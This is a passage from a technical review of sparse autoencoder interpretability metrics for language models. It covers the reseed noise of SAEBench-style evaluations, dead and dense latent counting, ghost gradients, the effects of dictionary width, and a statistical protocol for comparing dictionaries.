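Several of the evaluations use labelled concepts. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on the $k$ latents that best distinguish, say, French text from text in other languages. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the strength of the classifier's L1 penalty by cross-validation.

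Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as one between profession and gender. It zeroes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the $N$ latents most important for recognising one class and checks whether accuracy falls more for that class than for the others.

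For the first test, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. The spread of the five scores is the reseed noise, because the SAE did not change. If it has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Allowing for the uncertainty of estimating $s$ from only five runs, two SAEs must differ by at least

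$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. Here $t_{0.025,4} = 2.78$ comes from Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
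| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The same formula gives a minimum for TPP at $N = 10$ that is larger than the score itself. The minimums apply best to this SAE, because reseed noise differed by up to about a factor of two across the four SAEs Chanin tested.

Averaging several runs lowers the minimum difference, but by less than the audit suggests. The audit gives minimums of roughly $1.6s$ for three runs per SAE and $1.0s$ for five, while its formula, $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$ for $S$ runs, gives about $2.3s$ and $1.5s$. For automated interpretability, three runs would lower the minimum from 0.016 to about 0.009.

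Reseeding doesn't detect the effects of filtering, because each new seed draws another 1,000 latents for the interpretability test only from those that pass the filter. In the earlier example, the minimum-example rule raised the score by 0.038, more than twice the minimum reliable difference. Two groups using different rules on the same SAE could therefore report a difference that looked statistically reliable.

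Chanin also tested an SAE with random weights, tuning its threshold so that its L0 (124.5) nearly matched that of a trained SAE (124.7). L0 alone therefore could not distinguish the two. On automated interpretability, the trained SAE scored 0.790 and the random one 0.694, which is no better than the score of about 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering "inactive".

In another variant, he shuffled the decoder directions of the trained SAE. The scores for automated interpretability and both kinds of probing hardly changed, because these tests use only the encoder, while SCR and TPP fell to nearly zero. An SAE can therefore score high on the encoder-based tests even if its decoder is useless.

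The training runs raised further doubts about SCR and TPP. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each. Two used BatchTopK, and two were Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one. As training continued, SCR and TPP scores at $N = 500$ declined for all four, as though the SAEs were getting worse. Even at $N = 10$, SCR declined for both BatchTopK SAEs.

Chanin then compared the differences between the four SAEs with the fluctuations between checkpoints of a single run. For reconstruction error, the differences were 14 times as large as the fluctuations. The ratio was between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes but only 1.8 for automated interpretability, so comparing two SAEs at a single checkpoint might rank them wrongly on interpretability.

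A harder test used four similar Matryoshka variants, each trained with three random seeds. Chanin calculated how much of each metric's variance came from the choice of variant rather than from the training seed or checkpoint:

| Metric | Share of variance due to the SAE variant |
|---|---|
| Alive fraction | 78% |
| Reconstruction error | 39% |
| sae-probes, $k = 1$ | 27% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% |
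| TPP, $N = 10$ | 10% |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 9% |

Pure noise would produce a share above 20% less than once in a thousand trials. For SCR and TPP at $N = 10$, each training seed gave a different best variant.

The alive fraction came first, and it ranked the variants in the same order for all three seeds. That fits its high repeatability at a fixed window. But a longer window could change this order if one variant had many latents that rarely fire and another had fewer latents that are truly dead.

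For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data with known features. He compared their scores with the average cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its matching true feature. For concepts involving features that the SAEs had room to learn, sparse probing scores at $k = 16$ had rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 with this similarity. The correlation for SCR was 0.65 at $N = 10$ but −0.64 at $N = 500$, and for TPP it was about zero at $N = 10$. Even at $N = 10$, an SAE built from the true features scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin could not test automated interpretability because the synthetic data contains no text.

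The audit did not vary the counting window or activation threshold. Its closest test was to train new SAEs after changing how often the synthetic features fired. When features fired 1.5 times as often, SCR's correlation with quality at $N = 10$ fell from 0.65 to −0.10. The new correlation came from only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, so its exact value is uncertain. The drop still suggests that a benchmark that is valid for one distribution of firing rates may not be valid for another.

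Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics he tested. Counting choices also have little effect on sae-probes, because its classifiers use latent values directly, without firing counts or an activation threshold. A rare latent can score high if the labelled texts contain enough examples of its concept. However, the 113 datasets cover only a small part of what a large dictionary might represent.

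SAEBench's unlearning test, which Chanin left out because it requires chat models, depends on firing rates. It compares how often latents fire on biology texts and on Wikipedia articles, then suppresses the latents associated with biology. If the Wikipedia sample is small, a latent may seem specific to biology only because the other contexts in which it fires don't appear in the sample.

### Metrics compared

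In the table below, M marks a published measurement and D marks a result derived from a definition or from the model calculations above. "Higher threshold" means a higher cut-off for counting a latent as active, with the SAE's activation function unchanged.

| Metric | More tokens | Different text | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Settles quickly; error of about 0.1% at 4 million tokens (D) | Rose from 50 to 55 on long documents (M) | Falls or stays the same (D) |
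| Reconstruction error | Settles quickly without extreme tokens; error of about 0.6% at 410,000 tokens (D) | Unexplained variance ranged from 2.4% to 11.9% in Delisle and Tan's tests (M) | No change (D) |
| Share of dense latents | Settles quickly, except for latents near the 10% line (D) | Changes with topic and context length (D) | Falls or stays the same (D) |
| Alive fraction | Rises from 58% at $10^5$ tokens to 98% at $10^7$ (D) | Ranged from 85% to 99% (M) | Falls or stays the same (D) |
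| Lowest nonzero density | Falls as $1/N$ while any latent has fired only once (D) | Stays at $1/N$ under the same condition (D) | Stays at $1/N$ under the same condition (D) |
| Interpretability, equal weights | Shifts if newly included latents score differently (D) | Share of latents with over 200 firings rose from 70% to 85% (M) | Score rose as fewer latents remained (M) |
| Interpretability, weighted by firing rate | Changes little as rare latents enter (D) | Changes with the weights (D) | Changes with the weights (D) |
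| sae-probes | Uses no counting window (D) | Depends on the labelled datasets (D) | No change (D) |
| SCR and TPP | Use no counting window (D) | SCR's correlation with quality fell from 0.65 to −0.10 in synthetic data with higher firing rates (M) | No change (D) |
| Unlearning score | May change which latents the test suppresses (D) | Depends on both comparison texts (D) | May change which latents the test suppresses (D) |

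## Comparisons between dictionaries that counting choices can distort

Anthropic has documented one case in which errors in flagging dead features changed how its SAEs trained. Nobody has shown that the published rankings of widths, training methods or activation functions are wrong, but some may be distorted because they depend on a window or cut-off that the researchers could have set differently.

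### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic introduced ghost gradients, an extra loss term meant to revive dead latents. The training code flags a latent as dead if it has not fired for two million tokens, then runs the flagged latents through the SAE a second time with an exponential function in place of ReLU. An exponential is always positive and rising, so even a latent with a very negative pre-activation gets a gradient. The code scales the output of this second pass to half the length of the reconstruction error and penalises the difference between the scaled output and the error, which pushes the flagged latents to represent what the live ones miss. Gao and colleagues later modelled AuxK on this method.

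Anthropic found that ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none. The resulting SAEs performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of live latents. The extra term roughly doubled the compute, but Anthropic thought it was often worthwhile because more than half the latents in very large SAEs could die even with resampling.

A month later, Anthropic reported that a bug in its code had marked every latent as dead for the first $K$ steps, so ghost gradients had acted on the whole dictionary at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. That loss excluded the ghost term, so the increase did not come merely from summing different terms. Anthropic also reported that ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in first experiments on larger ones.

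A replication in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* suggests why the bug helped. The team found that ghost gradients were better than no remedy but typically worse than resampling. They worked out the gradient and noticed that each flagged latent's update is inversely proportional to the number of flagged latents. A flagged latent would therefore receive an update 100 times larger when 1% of the dictionary is flagged than when all of it is. The team saw no reason why reviving one latent should depend on how many others were dead, so they multiplied the ghost loss by the fraction of latents flagged. This removed the dependence and made the method competitive with resampling on models ranging from one layer to 2.8 billion parameters.

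The team then deliberately reproduced the bug by treating all latents as dead for up to 100,000 steps. Longer periods steadily improved results with the original loss but made little difference with the rescaled loss. The bug therefore probably helped because it made the updates smaller, not because live latents benefit from being treated as dead.

Google DeepMind's training runs also occasionally collapsed when latents wrongly flagged as dead fired strongly, because the exponential made their activations enormous. A pre-activation of 10 stays at 10 under ReLU but becomes about 22,000 under the exponential. Capping the exponential at 1 for positive pre-activations solved the problem. False flags are to be expected with a short window. With Anthropic's limit of two million tokens, a latent that fires once per million tokens would be flagged about 14% of the time.

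Under the original loss, the window also affects the strength of the treatment. In the model dictionary, where every latent can fire, a window of two million tokens would flag about 8% of latents and a window of ten million about 2%. The update on each flagged latent would be about four times larger with the longer window, so a researcher who compared the two windows would be changing both the number of flagged latents and the size of their updates.

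The episode shows that flagging latents as dead during training can change the dictionary, and that a faulty flag can look like an improvement. It is weak evidence about the best window for the flag, since neither team reports varying the two-million-token limit. It also does not cast doubt on published shares of dead latents, because the bug affected which latents received an extra gradient during training, not how anyone counted them afterwards.

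In March 2024, Anthropic reported that after bug fixes and other changes to its training, several earlier interventions no longer gave meaningful improvements. Its two earlier reports now carry notices linking to this update for its revised view of ghost gradients. The advantage that ghost gradients originally showed over resampling may have depended on a training setup that Anthropic has since replaced.

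### Wider dictionaries at the same L0

An SAE that activates $k$ of its $n$ latents on every token has a mean density of $k/n$, so a dictionary 32 times wider with the same $k$ has a mean density 32 times lower. On a logarithmic axis, this shifts the mean density down by $\log_{10} 32$, or about 1.5 powers of ten, regardless of what the language model represents.

The table shows the effect on dead counts for $k = 50$, assuming that every latent can fire and that the logarithm of density is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, as in the model dictionary.

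| Latents | Mean density | Apparent dead share, $N = 10^5$ | $N = 10^6$ | $N = 10^7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.15% | 13% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 131,072 | 0.038% | 28% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0048% | 59% | 25% | 6% |

If the shape of the curve stays the same, the apparent dead share depends only on $Nk/n$, the number of times the average latent is expected to fire. To give the average latent about 150 firings, a researcher would need to count 100,000 tokens for the narrowest dictionary in the table and 3.2 million for the widest.

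He and colleagues observed this shift in Llama Scope, where they trained SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents at $k = 50$. Firing frequencies were lower in the wider SAEs, as they expected. The predicted drop in the mean is 0.6 powers of ten. They consider a dictionary satisfactory if about 10% of its latents are inactive over 100,000 tokens, and they allow a higher share for larger SAEs. That allowance is sensible because, in the table, the apparent dead share over 100,000 tokens more than doubles from the first width to the second, although neither dictionary has any dead latents.

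Their other target, that fewer than 2% of latents should fire on more than 10% of tokens, is less useful because any SAE with an L0 of 50 meets it at either dictionary width. If 500 latents each fired on more than 10% of tokens, they would contribute more than 50 to L0, and 500 is only 1.5% of the narrower dictionary and 0.4% of the wider one.

A larger share of rare latents need not mean a worse dictionary. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) decomposes the unembedding matrix, which converts a language model's final activation vector into a score for each possible next token. At its larger sparsity budget, doubling the width raised the share of rarely active features but also improved reconstruction. At a fixed width, smaller budgets left more features unused. Both changes lower $k/n$. The inputs are the rows of the matrix, one per vocabulary token, so a count over all of them would have no sampling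 error, and a feature with a zero count would truly be unused.

Arithmetic can't explain every difference between widths. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of the language model Qwen3-8B. Increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 to 49,000 latents at the same L0 raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4%. If the L0 were 64, the average latent in the narrower SAE would fire about 390 times in just 100,000 tokens, and a dictionary with the shape assumed above would have an apparent dead share of only 7%. So most of the latents counted as dead in the narrower SAE probably really don't fire.

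The same paper offers more direct evidence from scoring latents by cosine similarity, so that longer activation vectors no longer produced larger pre-activations. With this scoring, only 28.2% of latents were dead at the smaller width, leaving about 11,800 live. The paper concludes that a larger dictionary does not fix dead features. This is true of the dead share, but without cosine scoring the number of live latents rose from about 3,700 at the smaller width to about 5,200 at the larger one.

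Comparing SAEs with equal $k$ and $n$ removes the effect of width. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) made this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B at three widths and three values of L0. In every setting, SAEs trained on attention outputs had substantially more dead latents than SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running sum to which all layers add their outputs. A difference in $k/n$ cannot be the cause, because the mean densities were the same. The paper links the extra dead latents to the attention outputs' low effective rank, meaning that most of their variation lies in relatively few directions. Activation outliers are another real cause of different death rates, as Simon, Adams and Zou found with identical SAEs on different models.

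### Twelve million live latents and seven percent dead

The two best-known figures for the share of dead latents come from very large SAEs. Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and 65% were dead, leaving about 12 million alive. Gao and colleagues cite that figure as an example of the problem they aimed to solve. Their own SAE on GPT-4 had 16 million latents, and 7% were dead, leaving about 15.6 million alive. Both groups called a latent dead if it had not fired in ten million tokens.

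Templeton and colleagues also trained two smaller SAEs, which allow a rough test of how much of their dead share comes from counting. Their paper says only that L0 was below 300 for all three SAEs, so the table uses 300 for each. It also assumes that no latent is truly dead. It shows two log-normal curves, one with the usual standard deviation of 1 and a broader one chosen to match the largest SAE.

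| Latents | Reported dead share | Live latents | Predicted from counting alone, standard deviation 1 | Predicted from counting alone, standard deviation 1.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1% | 30% |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 4% | 43% |
| 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 18% | 65% |

Neither curve fits all three SAEs. With the narrower one, counting explains only a small part of the latents that look dead in the two larger SAEs. Counting can explain the whole 65% if the curve is broader, but then nearly a third of the smallest SAE's latents should have looked dead too. Either the densities spread out as the dictionary grows, or the larger SAEs contain many latents that really cannot fire.

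Counting over more tokens would distinguish between these explanations for the largest SAE. If all of its latents were live and had the broad distribution, the share counted as dead would fall from 65% at ten million tokens to about 42% at 100 million. If about 61% were truly dead and the rest had the narrower distribution, the share would fall only to about 62%.

The difference in width between the two groups' SAEs probably explains little of the gap between their published figures. Halving the largest SAE's width at the same L0 would lower its predicted share by six or seven percentage points under either curve, while the published figures differ by 58 percentage points. It is reasonable to conclude that, by this definition, a larger share of the latents in the GPT-4 SAE were in use.

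The cause of the gap is harder to identify because the SAEs differed in language model, layer, text, activation function, training loss and possibly passage length. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens per passage, and a count over much longer passages would have missed more of the rare topics.

Gao and colleagues provide better evidence in experiments that changed one part of their method at a time. On GPT-2 small, with two million latents and $k = 32$, dead latents fell mostly because of the combination of AuxK and matching encoder and decoder directions at initialization. TopK itself does not seem necessary for a low share of dead latents, because their baseline SAEs generally had no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs.

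The 7% figure is also weaker evidence because its window matches the one that triggered AuxK. A count over 100 million tokens would at least show how many of the remaining 7% are rare. Other tests would be needed to show whether the revived latents represent anything useful.

Small details of a definition can matter when dead shares are low. Rajamanoharan and colleagues defined dead latents as those active on fewer than one in ten million tokens, and counted over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. One firing in 10.24 million tokens is just below that limit, so a latent that fired once would count as dead. But they left out special tokens, and if there were more than 240,000 of these, a latent that fired once would count as live. In the model dictionary, the apparent dead share would be about 4% if latents that fired once counted as dead and 2% if they counted as live.

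That ambiguity could change the ranking of their JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, which all had few dead latents. The Gated SAE trained with its original loss would still compare poorly, because it had around 40% dead latents at layer 20 even though it was the only type they trained with resampling.

### Dense latents and the choice of cut-off

Anthropic's tanh penalty is a case in which firing frequencies revealed a problem that L0 and reconstruction had hidden. The L1 penalty shrinks latent values because it keeps pushing them down however large they are. In February 2024, Anthropic tried replacing it with

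$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf_i)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. Its slope is $A$ when the latent is barely active, just as with an L1 penalty of strength $A$, but falls to 1% of that when $Bf_i = 3$. Strong activations therefore face almost no pressure to shrink.

The new SAEs did better on the usual measures, recovering more of the language model's performance at the same L0, often by a wide margin. But their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to a larger number of high-frequency latents, the densest of which fired on more than 10% of tokens. Varying $A$ and $B$ widely did not help, and increasing the penalty did not remove the dense latents, as a simple gradient-based account would predict. The results were preliminary, and Anthropic did not publish interpretability scores. But the frequencies of the densest latents rose considerably, so the finding does not seem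 to depend on a particular frequency cut-off.

The comparison between Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs depends on a counting choice. A Gated SAE uses one calculation to determine whether a latent is active and another to determine how strongly. If the two share weights, it is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE, but it is trained with a different loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs of all three types on Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents, and compared those that increased the language model's loss by similar amounts.

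With a cut-off of 10%, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more dense latents than Gated SAEs. With a cut-off of 1%, Gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more among the SAEs with the best reconstructions. The ranking of Gated and JumpReLU SAEs therefore depended on the cut-off. JumpReLU SAEs had a similar number of dense latents to TopK SAEs, or fewer, at both cut-offs and in every layer tested.

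Part of the reversal could come from L0. Gated SAEs reconstruct less accurately than JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, so they need a higher L0 to match their accuracy, and a higher L0 means more firings in total. But the same pattern appeared in the group's histograms for SAEs with an L0 of about 70. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had a small separate peak of very frequent latents. Gated SAEs lacked that peak but had a bulge at firing frequencies between 1% and 10%.

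Some reversal is inevitable when L0 is equal. Let $S(c)$ be the number of latents with a density above $c$. A latent with density $p_i$ is counted at every cut-off from 0 to $p_i$, so it adds $p_i$ to the area under the curve, and

$$\int_0^1 S(c)\,dc = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = L_0$$

If two SAEs have the same L0, their curves of the number of latents above each firing frequency have the same area underneath. Unless the curves are identical, each must be higher than the other somewhere. Suppose one SAE has 60 latents that fire on 40% of tokens and 800 that fire on 2%, while another has 20 that fire on 20% and 1,200 that fire on 3%. In each SAE, these latents contribute 40 to L0. The first SAE has three times as many latents above 10%, but the second has 42% more above 1%.

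The claim that one of two SAEs with equal L0 has more dense latents is therefore incomplete without a cut-off. Plotting $S(c)$ for both SAEs over the whole range of $c$ would show where the curves cross. The purpose of a comparison can still justify a single cut-off. If latents with frequencies above 10% are the ones that are hard to interpret, their number matters even if the ranking reverses at 1%.

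It is also unclear how many dense latents a good SAE should have. Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' subspace from the activations and retrained. Their results suggest that many dense latents reflect the language model rather than a fault in training. This held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

Their analysis of individual latents supports the same conclusion. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, about 20% of dense latents raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another 40% lie partly in a subspace that has little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing the directions of some of these latents changed the model's uncertainty about the next token far more than removing the directions of random latents.

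However, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their evidence shows that some dense latents are not defects, but it does not show that the extra ones in a TopK or JumpReLU SAE are all useful. An SAE with fewer dense latents might also represent the same signals with several moderately frequent ones. Removing the dense subspace of a JumpReLU SAE and training a Gated SAE on what remains would test this. If the Gated SAE's bulge between 1% and 10% shrank, the two types of SAE probably divide up the same signals differently.

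Counting latents can also overstate the number of dense signals. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens can be paired with another whose encoder and decoder directions are nearly opposite. One latent represents positive values along a line and the other represents negative values, so the two may correspond to one direction in the model.

The cut-off also affects comparisons between layers. Sun and colleagues plotted the share of latents with density above 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% at each layer. The share spiked in the first few layers at the two lower cut-offs but not at the higher ones, while it rose in the last two layers. The seven dense letter latents they list as examples have densities between 11% and 16%, so none would count as dense with a cut-off of 20%.

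### A protocol for comparing dictionaries

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by using the same counting method for both dictionaries and publishing a few more numbers. The following protocol needs one pass over a text sample for each SAE, plus some repeated training runs.

Both SAEs should be run on the same documents, cut to the same length, with the same special tokens left out. This removes differences caused by topic, position and passage length. It also reduces noise, because an unusual document affects both SAEs' statistics. If each alive fraction has a standard error of one percentage point and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for separate samples.

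**Dictionaries being compared should use the same threshold rule.** The simplest choice is to count every value above zero, the rule Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state in SynthSAEBench. An SAE trained with BatchTopK should run with its fixed inference threshold. To count stronger activations separately, researchers can set each SAE's threshold at the same quantile of its positive values, so that a difference in scale doesn't look like a difference in frequency. They can catch mismatched token counts by checking that the densities at the zero threshold add up to L0.

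Plotting the alive fraction at windows of 100,000, one million, ten million and 100 million tokens shows whether an SAE's latents that look dead in a short window fire in a longer one. If two SAEs' curves cross, their ranking at any single window is misleading. For SAEs with different values of $k/n$, a second plot against $Nk/n$ removes the shift caused by width alone, and the number of live latents should appear beside the percentage. At least one window should be much longer than the window used to trigger AuxK or resampling.

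*Beyond Token Scale* sets a good example for counts taken during training by reporting recent inactivity only once its full window of ten million token occurrences is available.

Reporting the number of zero counts separately from the density histogram, along with the counting window, avoids both creating false peaks and hiding silent latents. Interpretability scores need a similar note on how many latents a filter dropped. For dense latents, plotting $S(c)$ over a range of cut-offs avoids dependence on a single one.

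**Intervals based on the number of tokens are too narrow.** Resampling whole documents with replacement corrects this for L0 and the share of dense latents, but it biases the alive fraction downward. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the documents, so a latent that fired in only one document will be missing from about 37% of the resamples. A latent that never fired in the original sample cannot appear in any of them.

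Using separate blocks of documents avoids this bias. With ten million tokens, a researcher can form ten blocks of one million, calculate the difference in alive fraction within each, and divide the standard deviation of the ten differences by $\sqrt{10}$ to get the standard error of their mean. An interval based on this standard error applies to a window of one million tokens, not ten million.

**Each type of SAE should be trained with several seeds.** Intervals over documents describe the uncertainty about two particular SAEs, but they do not show whether retraining would produce the same advantage. With three seeds per method and a standard deviation of two percentage points between seeds, the average shares of dead features must differ by about 4.5 points to be distinguishable at the 95% level. Each seed should change the initial weights and the order of the training data, while the evaluation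 documents stay the same.
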